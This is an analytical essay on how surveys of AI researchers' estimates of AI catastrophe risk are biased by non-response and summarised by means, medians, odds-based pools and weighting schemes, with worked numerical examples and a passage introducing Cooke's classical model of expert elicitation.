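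The check doesn't rule out a subtler bias. People who have never thought about smarter-than-human machines may still feel a general unease about technology that makes an email on the future of AI more interesting to them. Respondents who had thought little about the subject could therefore be more uneasy than non-respondents who had thought equally little about it. The respondents who provide the best evidence against bias are also the ones who have thought least about their answers, and one commenter on the forum suspected that many of them write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". In reply to a similar worry, Grace says that someone who really believed in a tiny chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%.

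In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and none at all. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation and sending small batches. It could have revealed a large effect of a famous name in AI safety but not a modest one.

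**Gender, region and type of work.** For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Here the two groups do differ:

| Group | Response rate relative to the average | How the group's answers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Median of 5%, same as academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
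| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave 5% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, against 57.8% of everyone |
| Studied in Asia as undergraduates | 84% | Median of 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe |

None of these gaps biases the pooled estimate much. Women were about 10% of the people invited but replied at 66% of the average rate, so they made up about 6.6% of the replies, 3.4 points too few. Even if women's average estimate were ten points below men's, correcting their weight would lower the pooled mean by only about a third of a point. Correcting for region would instead show slightly more concern, because researchers who studied in Asia replied less often and gave higher estimates. The share giving 5% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome was slightly lower, at 48.0%, among researchers who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

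Grace's team could compare people who replied with people who didn't only on information found on web pages. Two female professors in Berlin, one who replied and one who didn't, may disagree completely about AI, and no adjustment for gender, region or employer would reveal it.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two objected to what such research might lead to, such as support for slowing AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. Grace infers that opinion might explain something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts it and thinks the effect would be small anyway.

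Twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the 10% figure can illustrate how much refusals might matter. If 10% of non-respondents refused on principle, they were 9% of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have put the risk below 10%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. In the December 2024 round, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, that share would be about 46%. Grace is right that the change is small, but it would take the median below 10%, because the share would fall below half.

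### How far the silent majority could move the result

The December 2024 replies came from 10% of those invited. Of these respondents, 51%, or 5.1% of everyone invited, put the risk at 10% or more. Without further checks, the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the other 90% agreed, to about 95%, if all of them did.

This range is always as wide as the share of people who did not reply. It is 85 points for a 15% response rate and 96 for O'Donovan's 4%. Even at the 60% required by *JAMA* it is 40 points, so a result of 51% among respondents could mean anything from 31% to 71% of everyone invited. O'Donovan's survey may well be the one Portfolio mentions, in which 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern, since the sizes match. If so, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%, and anyone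 who rejects AI Impacts' figures because of the response rate can't consistently quote the 3%.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about people who didn't answer. One option is to assume that the share of non-respondents who would have put the risk at 10% or more is within 20 points of the respondents' 51%, or between 31% and 71%. The share among everyone invited would then be between 33% and 69%. This range depends mostly on the assumption, because non-respondents are nine-tenths of the people invited.

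It is more useful to make an assumption about behaviour, namely how much likelier a worried person is to reply. Call people who put the risk at 10% or more "worried", let s be their share among respondents, and let k be their response rate divided by everyone else's. For each reply from a worried person there are k times fewer worried people behind it than there would be for an unworried reply, so the share among everyone invited is:

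q = s / (s + k·(1 − s))

With s = 51% and an overall response rate of 10%, this gives:

| k | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 15.1% | 68% |
| 0.67 | 8.4% | 12.5% | 61% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 41% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 6.6% | 26% |
| 19 | 100% | 5.2% | 5% |

The 5% at the bottom of the range would require every worried researcher on the list to reply and only one in twenty of the others, which is very unlikely. A commenter replying to lilly on the forum did a similar calculation for the 2023 survey, where about 40% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more. He found that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as the others, the true figure would be roughly half that, but he thought a difference that large implausible for a survey advertised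 as being about progress in AI. The biggest gaps in response rates between groups such as academics and industry staff were about 1.5 to 1, and he expected the effect of opinion to be no larger. If the same limit applied to the December 2024 survey, between 41% and 61% of the researchers invited would put the risk at 10% or more.

That is still a large number of worried researchers, and the checks on prior thought and dropping out make k = 3 hard to defend. The published medians are more sensitive to who replies. A median stays at or above a threshold only while at least half the population does, and the formula gives exactly half when k = s / (1 − s). For the 51%, this is 1.04, so worried people need to be only 4% likelier to reply for the December 2024 median to fall below 10%. For the 57.8% who gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome in 2023, it is 1.37, still inside the commenter's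 range. A survey with this response rate isn't precise enough to support statements such as "the median researcher says 10%", but "a substantial minority of researchers say 10% or more" holds under any reasonable assumption about the people who didn't reply.

### Invited panels and audiences that choose themselves

The Forecasting Research Institute invites experts to join its LEAP panel. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek article relaying a Bloomberg report, says the project tracks how accurate its panellists' forecasts are over time, which an anonymous one-off survey cannot do. Changes in the median are also easier to interpret when a panel keeps the same members, because they are less likely to come from a change in who replied.

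The organisers of an invited panel have to decide who is an expert, and different organisers would invite different people. Outsiders have no list of authors against which to check the choice. The invitation also has to explain what people are joining, and those willing to make regular forecasts about AI are likely to be unusually interested in it. A high response rate within the panel would be little evidence against this bias, since people who found the idea tedious would have declined at the start.

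In other cases respondents select themselves entirely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The organisers advertised the event to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About 180 people came and 129 filled in the survey beforehand, a response rate of about 72%, which would meet *JAMA*'s standard. Their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%.

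Non-response has little to do with that number. Almost all the selection took place when people decided whether to attend the Wednesday evening event, and the same question put to everyone on the bookshop's mailing list might have produced a very different mean. Answers to another of the survey's questions suggest how large the difference could be. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Part of the gap must come from the passage of time and from age, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The lecture took place at Harvard, but 64 of the 89 were outside academia, so the 93% describes guests at a public event rather than people at Harvard.

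The audience's mean estimate also rose during the evening, to 56.9%, after a talk of about 13 minutes, a moderated conversation that included counterarguments, and questions. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept theirs the same and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, although the survey was anonymous. Matching the two surveys also excluded 40 people who filled in only the first and 24 who filled in only the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the rise among those who stayed overstates the effect on the whole audience.

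## Why is the mean so much higher than the median?

The choice between mean and median matters a good deal for machine learning researchers. Their mean was nearly twice their median in December 2024 (18.3% against 10%) and more than three times their median in 2023. The choice hardly mattered for the Harvard audience, whose mean and median were both around 50%.

The political commentator Richard Hanania reports that in the December 2024 answers, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three-quarters gave 25% or less, with answers as high as 100%. The lowest quarter therefore added at most 0.25 points to the mean (a quarter of 1%), the next at most 2.5 and the third at most 6.25, for a total of at most 9. The mean is about 18, so the top quarter accounts for at least half of it, and its answers averaged at least 37%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói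 félnek* (2026) reports nearly the same share at the top, with 26% of respondents giving 25% or more across three wordings of the question.

Large answers raise the mean this much because no answer can go below zero to balance them. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. For any median m, the mean can range from m/2 (if the lower half all say 0 and the upper half all say m) to (1 + m)/2 (if the lower half all say m and the upper half all say 100%). With a median of 5%, the mean can therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

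If that explanation is right, the gap should shrink as the median approaches 50% and reverse beyond it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that tests this. AI researchers estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and that one would exist by later dates. The median for 2024 was 1% and the mean 12.5%. For 2034, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. For 2100, the mean was 61%, below the median of 70%.

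A low median produces a gap only if people also disagree. The answers from the chat models that Kauk polled had almost the same mean and median, because few were far from 10%. The researchers' answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, which is larger than their mean. If those answers were spread evenly on both sides of the mean, none could be further from it than zero is, so the standard deviation couldn't be larger than the mean.

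The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more, and those nine supplied at least 10.7 points of the mean of 34%. The choice of statistic also changes how far apart the groups look. The safety leaders' median is 2.5 times that of the researchers in December 2024, but their mean is only 1.9 times as high. (The leaders' question covered every cause, not only AI.)

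The XPT had the widest spread. Seven participants put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. Even among the other participants, the 95th percentile estimate was nearly 400,000 times the 5th percentile estimate.

### Ten respondents

Ten invented respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The mean is 18.4% and the median is 5%, which is close to what AI Impacts found in 2023. The two highest answers contribute 14 of the mean's 18.4 percentage points, and the five lowest contribute less than one.

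Suppose that one of the ten has the right estimate and nobody can tell who. Each person then has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is a tenth of 0.1%, plus a tenth of 0.5%, and so on. That sum is the mean. A government needs it to compare expected losses, because an expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is about 1.5 billion deaths using the mean of 18.4% and 400 million using the median of 5%. The median would still give 400 million if the people at 50% and 90% had said 6%.

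There is a reason for a high answer to move the mean so much more than a low one, though it may look unfair. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that estimates of risks with low probabilities and very high stakes have to allow for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Suppose someone's argument puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.05%, or 500 times the original figure. Someone who starts at 50% and makes the same allowance ends up at 49.6%. Doubt about one's own reasoning therefore raises tiny estimates a lot and barely moves large ones. The paper also applies this test to itself and finds that even a 90% chance that its own method is flawed should not change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

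The weak part of the case for the mean is the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be right. It would be a strange coincidence if the person at 90% had the same chance as everyone else, and that one answer, which may be careless, adds 9 points to the mean. Some people doubt that the exact number matters. A reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, which would cut the risk by a few factors of ten. That seems right for deciding whether to do anything at all, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend or whether to accept a risk in return for the benefits of AI, because the expected loss then has to be compared with the spending or the benefits.

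### What the median leaves out

Exaggeration has little effect on the median. If the person at 20% writes 100% to alarm politicians, the mean rises by 8 points to 26.4% and the median stays at 5%. Understatement affects the mean much less. If the same person writes 0% to calm politicians, the mean falls by only 2 points, though the median also falls, to 3.5%, because the person has moved from the upper half to the lower one. So anyone who suspects that some respondents are campaigning, and can't identify them, has a good reason to prefer the median.

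The drawback is that the median doesn't depend on how high the top half goes. In the example, if the four people above 5% all said 6%, the mean would be 3.8%, and if they all said 100%, it would be 41.4%, but the median would be 5% either way. If 51 of 100 engineers were certain that a bridge would stand and 49 were certain that it would fall, their median probability of collapse would be zero, but most people would still avoid driving over it.

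The median describes a typical group member's belief well, and surveys often use it for that purpose. It is much harder to defend as the probability a decision-maker should use, unless the answers far from the middle are mostly mistakes.

### Zeros and the geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters prefer a third statistic, which works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

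o = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 90% is odds of 9, and 1% is odds of about 0.0101. To get the geometric mean of odds, multiply everybody's odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of people, and turn the result back into a probability:

G = (o1 × o2 × ... × on)^(1/n)

P = G / (1 + G)

With equal weights this is the same as the geometric pool. For the ten respondents G is 0.061, so P is 5.8%, not far above the median. Unlike the median, P depends on every answer. Changing an answer from 0.1% to 1% has about as much effect as changing it from 10% to 53%, because both changes multiply the odds by about ten.

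The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a discovery halves everybody's odds of catastrophe. This halves each number in the product, so it halves G too, and it doesn't matter whether people update before or after pooling. With the mean, the order changes the answer. If the ten respondents each halve their odds, the mean of their new probabilities is 13.8%, but halving the odds of the pooled 18.4% gives 10.1%.

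The geometric mean of odds copes badly with answers near zero, though, as the table shows.

| Change to the ten answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Drop the 90% | 10.4% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Drop the 0.1% | 20.4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Change the 0.1% to one in a million | 18.4% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Change the 0.1% to 0% | 18.4% | 5% | 0% |
| Change the 20% to 100% | 26.4% | 5% | 100% |

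One answer of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other nine people think. One answer of 100% has infinite odds and drives the result to 100%. If a survey has both, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Kauk notes that the AI Impacts respondents gave estimates from 0% to 100%, so nobody can compute the geometric mean of their odds without first changing or removing some answers.

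A literal zero is hard to believe, because someone whose odds are zero could never be persuaded otherwise by any amount of evidence. Most people who write 0% presumably mean "too small to bother with". An organiser can replace the zero with a small number, but the pooled estimate depends on which number they choose. In the example, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 5.8%, replacing it with one in a million gives 3.0%, and leaving the person out gives 8.8%. The pooled estimate therefore varies by a factor of about three depending on how the organiser treats one respondent.

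Leaving out the zeros also changes whose views the pooled estimate represents. In the XPT, it would remove the seven participants who were most confident that AI won't cause extinction, six of whom came from the same group.

### Trimming

Trimming means dropping the most extreme answers before averaging the rest. Dropping only the 90% answer lowers the example's mean from 18.4% to 10.4%. That is a large effect for one person in ten, and dropping the highest answer while keeping the lowest is hard to justify.

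Dropping the same number of answers from each end still lowers the mean, because the high answers are much further from the middle than the low ones. The mean is 11.7% without the highest and lowest answers, 7.2% without two from each end, and 5.5% without three. Dropping four from each end leaves only the two answers of 5%, so the trimmed mean equals the median. An organiser who chooses how much to trim after seeing the data can therefore publish 18%, 12%, 7% or 5% and describe the method accurately each time. To prevent this, the rule has to be fixed before the answers come in.

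It also helps if the rule for excluding respondents doesn't depend on how high their answers are. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, and would have removed them whatever they thought about extinction. A rule that removes people for answering 90% gives zero weight to an opinion the survey was meant to measure.

### Are the extreme answers noise?

Whether to use the mean depends largely on whether the high answers are real opinions. Some answers are clearly approximate, since people write 5% or 10% much more often than 4% or 11%, and someone who writes 50% may mean that they have no idea. In the example, if the person who wrote 50% had no idea and would have settled on 5% after some thought, the mean should be 13.9%. Rounding low answers affects the mean less but the median more. If the two people at 5% really thought 3%, the mean would drop by 0.4 points and the median from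 5% to 3%.

Noise can also create a gap between the mean and the median, even when nobody disagrees. Suppose everyone in a group thinks the risk is 5%, but a third overstate the odds by a factor of four and another third understate them by the same factor. Their answers are 17.4%, 5% and 1.3%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 5%, but the mean is 7.9%. Errors in the odds that go equally in both directions raise the mean, again because of the floor at zero.

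Errors of that size aren't enough to explain the survey results. Someone whose real opinion was 5% would have to overstate the odds by a factor of 44 to answer 70%, the 95th percentile in 2023. More careful thought probably wouldn't remove the high answers either, since the researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher answers than the sample as a whole.

The direct way to measure noise is to ask the same respondent again. Kauk did this with his chat models and found that only about 54% of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their settings. The other 46% came from the same model answering the same question differently on different runs. Averaging five runs raised the 54% to 85%. No such figure exists for the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, who answer each question once. If AI Impacts asked a few hundred of them again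 a month later, it would learn how much of the 23-point standard deviation is disagreement rather than noise.

Careless answers probably don't explain the disagreement in the XPT, because participants had plenty of time to correct them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. But discussion wouldn't remove an error caused by the way the organisers asked for the number.

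In their 2023 report on the tournament, Karger's team described how the way a question is asked can change the answers. Before asking one group of respondents about extinction, they listed the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000. The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of writing a percentage. Their answers on extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given as percentages, a difference that would turn an estimate of 5% into something like one in ten million. If the effect is general, surveys that ask for percentages mostly measure the habit of thinking in whole numbers between 0 and 100, and both the mean and the median are far too high.

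In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a tiny estimate would round to 0% or 1%, and that the higher answers would also be hard to explain. If respondents who wrote 5% meant less than 1%, it isn't clear what the many who wrote figures like 10% or 50% meant. It would be odd if they were all confused attempts to write a minuscule number, and just as odd if the true answers included many above 10% and hardly any around 5%. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been found only once. Even if it holds up with other groups, including people with a lot of quantitative training, someone would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable than the percentages.

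Her last point is the most important one. The lightning example is a hint too. A respondent who has just read "1 in 300,000" may pick a large X for the same reason that a respondent faced with a percentage picks a number like 5. The experiment shows that at least one of the formats produces badly wrong answers, but not which one. The superforecasters offer some help, because they have practice with small probabilities. Their median for AI-caused extinction was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is 13 times lower than 5%, but still tens of thousands of times higher than one in ten million. They may be wrong as well, but their answers were not close to the "1 in X" answers.

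Grace concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may mean tiny fractions of a percent, but says this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. Among the ten respondents, if the four below 5% all meant one in ten million, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall only from 18.4% to 18.0%. The geometric mean of odds, however, would fall from 5.8% to 0.08%, so anyone who wants to use it first has to find out what people mean when they write 1%.

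## Should every respondent count equally?

AI Impacts gives a doctoral student who has barely thought about extinction the same weight as a professor who has studied it for a decade. The case for equal weighting comes largely from economists and statisticians who combine forecasts of things like inflation, and only part of it applies to a catastrophe that can happen at most once.

### The case for equal weights

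One argument for equal weights is that people can't agree on who deserves more. An engineer who trains large models may want technical knowledge to count, a superforecaster a record of accurate forecasts, and a safety researcher years spent on the question, so each criterion favours the person proposing it. Equal weights avoid this dispute, and they are the right choice when an organiser has no information that distinguishes the respondents. According to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), statisticians have shown that the simple average is the best weighted average if all the forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation.

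But organisers usually know something about how their respondents differ. AI Impacts, for example, asks its respondents how much they have thought about smarter-than-human machines. An organiser who suspects that careful thought helps a little should give careful respondents a little more weight, even though nobody knows how much it helps. And if the lack of an agreed ground for preferring anyone required equal weights, it would also rule out the survey's sampling frame, which already prefers people who published at six AI venues to the rest of humanity.

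A better argument is that unequal weights often make forecasts worse. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works and found that simple averages often do as well as complicated weightings. In one competition covering 1,001 economic time series, the organisers combined forecasts from many methods in two ways. Both combinations did well, but the simple average did better. Two studies also set weights using the correlations between forecasters' errors, and both found that ignoring the correlations is usually better.

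Later work has mostly confirmed this. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named it the "forecast combination puzzle", because in theory good weights should beat equal ones. Most explanations blame the error in estimating the weights. Suppose that two forecasters make unbiased and unrelated errors, and that the average squared error is 1 for the better forecaster and 2 for the other. If the better one has weight w, the average squared error of the pool is:

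w² + 2·(1 − w)²

The best weight on the better forecaster is w = 2/3, which gives an error of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, so perfect weights reduce the error by only 11%. Someone who estimates w from a short record beats equal weights only if the estimate falls between 0.5 and 0.83. Someone who mistakes the worse forecaster for the better one and uses w = 1/3 gets an error of 1.

This evidence comes from quantities that people forecast repeatedly and later observe. It compares equal weights with weights estimated from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophe. It therefore can't show that equal weights beat weights chosen another way, such as by scores on test questions about other subjects. But it suggests caution about unequal weights, since even economists with decades of data often estimate weights too poorly to gain from them.

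Averaging also works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues say that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. Poor forecasters also make a combination worse, and several studies have found gains from averaging only the most accurate ones. The success of equal weights in economics is therefore partly a success of choosing whom to average. (Francis Galton's famous crowd, whose 787 guesses averaged out remarkably close to the weight of an ox, had at least seen the ox.)

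Equal weights also make a pool harder to manipulate. An organiser can't raise the result by giving more weight to pessimists, and no single respondent has much influence. If one of 1,500 researchers answers 100% instead of 20% to frighten politicians, the mean rises by 0.05 percentage points. If that researcher had a tenth of the total weight, it would rise by 8 points.

Equal weighting doesn't protect a pooled estimate against groups, because a group gains influence by bringing more people. If 300 campaigners who all answer 90% join 1,500 researchers whose mean is 18%, the mean becomes 30%. AI Impacts prevents this by inviting only people on its author list, so the list protects the result more than the weights do.

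Exaggeration can make pooled forecasts more accurate in some settings. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of contests in which only the best forecaster wins. Forecasters in these contests do best by exaggerating whatever they alone know, which makes the forecasts more diverse and their simple average more accurate. But those forecasters exaggerate in different directions and expect to be scored. Respondents who want to alarm a parliament all exaggerate upward, and nobody will score their answers in time to matter.

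### Equal between whom?

Suppose that somebody wants to pool 1,500 machine learning researchers, whose mean is 18%, with 60 safety leaders, whose mean is 34%. These figures are close to the real ones, although the leaders' question covered catastrophe from any cause, so the pool is only an illustration. If every person has the same weight, the result is:

(1,500 × 18% + 60 × 34%) / 1,560 = 18.6%

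Equal weighting can mean giving the same weight to each group or to each person. If each group has the same weight, the pooled estimate is 26%, and each leader counts 25 times as much as each researcher. If each person has the same weight, the leaders together have less than 4% of the total, and the estimate would fall by only 1.3 points if they all changed their answers to zero.

Counting every respondent equally makes sense if the pool should represent its members fairly. It is harder to defend as a way of finding the truth, because each group's weight in the estimate depends on how many of its members reply, which has little to do with how good their judgment is.

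Giving each profession equal weight stops a large group from outweighing a small one, but the result depends on where the organiser draws the boundaries. Splitting the researchers into academics and industry staff, each with a mean of 18%, makes three groups and lowers the pooled estimate from 26% to 23.3%. Splitting the leaders into technical and policy people instead raises it to 28.7%. An organiser could justify either split, so the estimate can change even when every respondent's answer stays the same.

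Experts' disagreements may also have little to do with their professions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the LEAP panel's early questions about AI progress. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Giving every profession the same share would barely change LEAP's results on those questions, because people with the same job disagree with one another about as much as people with different jobs do.

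A third option is to count schools of thought. One school might hold that a system much more capable than humans will probably pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Another might hold that AI will remain a tool that companies and governments can control. If a thousand people accept an argument because they read it in the same book, they have arguably contributed one argument and should share one weight.

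Giving each school of thought equal weight requires someone to decide what counts as a separate school, and the easiest way to recognise a school is by its conclusion. Anyone who wanted a higher estimate could divide the pessimists into four schools and leave the optimists in one. Equal weighting would also count a theory with three supporters as heavily as one that 3,000 people had accepted after checking it themselves. A school's size is some evidence for its view, and it is stronger evidence if the members reached that view independently.

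### How many independent opinions are there?

Treat each respondent's credence as the right answer plus an error. Take the right answer to be the credence that a perfectly careful person would hold given today's evidence. Suppose that each error has variance v and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average of n credences is then:

(v / n)·(1 + (n − 1)·r)

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v / n, so it would shrink towards zero as more people answered. To find the number m of independent people who would do as well as these n, set v / m equal to the expression above. This gives:

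m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With n = 1,500 and r = 0.2, m is about 5. Doubling the number of respondents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1 / r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, describe the amount added by another expert whose opinion correlates with those of the existing experts as "usually very little". Studies of human judgment are consistent with this. Clemen's review cites one that recommends consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, and another that found most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two or three.

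Dependence also affects whether to count people or groups. If the two groups' errors are unrelated to each other and equally large, each group's best weight is proportional to the number of independent opinions it is worth. The table applies this rule to the 1,500 researchers and the 60 leaders.

| Correlation within each group (r) | Researchers are worth | Leaders are worth | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
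| 0 | 1,500 | 60 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 94 | 38 | 22.6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 15 | 25.0% |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25.9% |

The best rule gives every person equal weight if there is no correlation, but even a modest correlation makes it best to weight the two groups almost equally, despite the larger number of researchers. The table assumes the same r in both groups. If r were 0.1 among the researchers and 0.5 among the leaders, who have a smaller professional circle, the researchers would count as ten independent people and the leaders as two, and the pooled estimate would be 20.6%.

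There are good reasons to expect a high r. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, treats shared information as the source of dependence between experts, and people who think about AI risk share a lot of it. Many have read the same few books and forum posts, so a flaw in a popular argument would mislead all of them in the same direction. They have also seen earlier surveys. A researcher who remembers that the typical answer was 5%, or that Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20%, may start from that figure and adjust it a little. Colleagues at the same company see the same internal test results, hear the same arguments and may have the same financial interest in the company's success. Everyone who answers a survey also answers the same wording in the same format, so if people exaggerate small risks when they write percentages, all the answers will be too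 high.

Agreement can still be informative. Astronomers who use the same tables agree about the date of the next eclipse, and they are right. Correlated opinions are a problem only when people's errors are correlated too, so shared evidence does harm only to the extent that it misleads.

Nobody can measure the correlation r between respondents' errors on AI catastrophe. Statisticians estimate r by comparing many forecasts with many outcomes, and here there is one event and no outcome yet. They can't infer it from the spread of the answers either, because the spread would be the same if everyone's answer were 10 points too high. On the assumptions above, the variance of respondents' answers around their own average is only about v·(1 − r), because an error that everyone shares doesn't change anyone's distance from that average.

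Correlated errors can greatly increase the margin of error. The researchers' answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so with 1,500 independent respondents the standard error of the mean would be about 0.6 points. If the respondents' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, it would be about 10.3 points, which is most of the mean itself. A survey can therefore measure its respondents' average opinion to within a point and still give very little indication of how close that opinion is to the right answer.

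### Is the share of experts a probability?

Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. The linear pool can equate the two. If 10 of 100 experts are certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and the other 90 are certain that it won't, the linear pool is 10%, the share of believers. If the organiser then invites 100 more experts who are equally certain that it won't, the pool falls to 5%, although nothing about AI has changed.

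Defenders of pooling can reply that a government has to act on some number. Whether or not it spends a billion dollars on making AI safer, it acts as if the risk had a certain size, and if it refuses to average the experts' estimates, an official just picks the number without explaining it. That is a fair reply when the decision depends on the number. But if a precaution is worth its cost at a risk of 1% as well as at 34%, the government can adopt it without averaging anything. If it is worth its cost only above 30%, officials would learn more from finding out why the experts disagree than from an average of 26%.

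A more technical reply is that the fraction of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is true, but is still evidence about it. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts hold a view, that each expert is right 60% of the time, and that they judge independently. Starting from even odds, each supporter multiplies the odds that the view is true by 1.5, and each opponent divides them by 1.5. With 20 more supporters than opponents, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to one, so the probability is well above 99% even though only 60% of the experts hold the view. If the experts' judgments are so correlated that they are worth only five independent ones, three for the view and two against, the odds are 1.5 to one and the probability is 60%. If experts were right only 40% of the time on this kind of question, the same majority would be evidence against the view.

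The reply is correct, but Keith's objection still applies to AI catastrophe. Converting a headcount of experts into a probability requires knowing how reliable and how independent they are, and nobody knows either for this question.

### The LEAP scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute also confused a share with a probability when it first reported LEAP's 23% for rapid progress. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match for what had happened.

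The share an expert forecasts can be far from the probability they hold. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share that will choose it by mistake if it isn't. The share the expert should expect is:

p·a + (1 − p)·b

An expert who forecasts a share of 23% must have a p of about 21% if they expect the panel to be fairly good at recognising rapid progress (a = 90%, b = 5%). With the same forecast, p is about 4% if they think the panel is easily impressed (a = 90%, b = 20%), and about 33% if they think it is slow to admit that progress has been rapid (a = 60%, b = 5%).

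The institute asked about the panel because nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true, but in 2030 the organisers can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Its researchers also argued that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the panellist expects others to conclude. But one answer can't reveal both. A critic suggested also asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, and then for the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if a scenario comes true. The first answer would show what they believe, and the organisers could score the second.

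The institute's corrected wording matches the question it asked, but some panellists may have answered a different question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

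## Can scores on test questions set the weights?

An organiser who doesn't want to count everyone equally can test the respondents and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the 1980s. Experts answer the question the organiser cares about, along with seed questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Their scores on the seed questions set their weights in a linear pool.

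### How the classical model works

Seed questions usually ask for a quantity. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a survey of 48 experts on food-borne illness. Laboratories tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and the experts were asked to estimate how many tested positive. The true number was 200. Each expert answers with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 50, 180 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is at most 50, a 50% chance that it is at most 180, and a 95% chance that it is at most 600.

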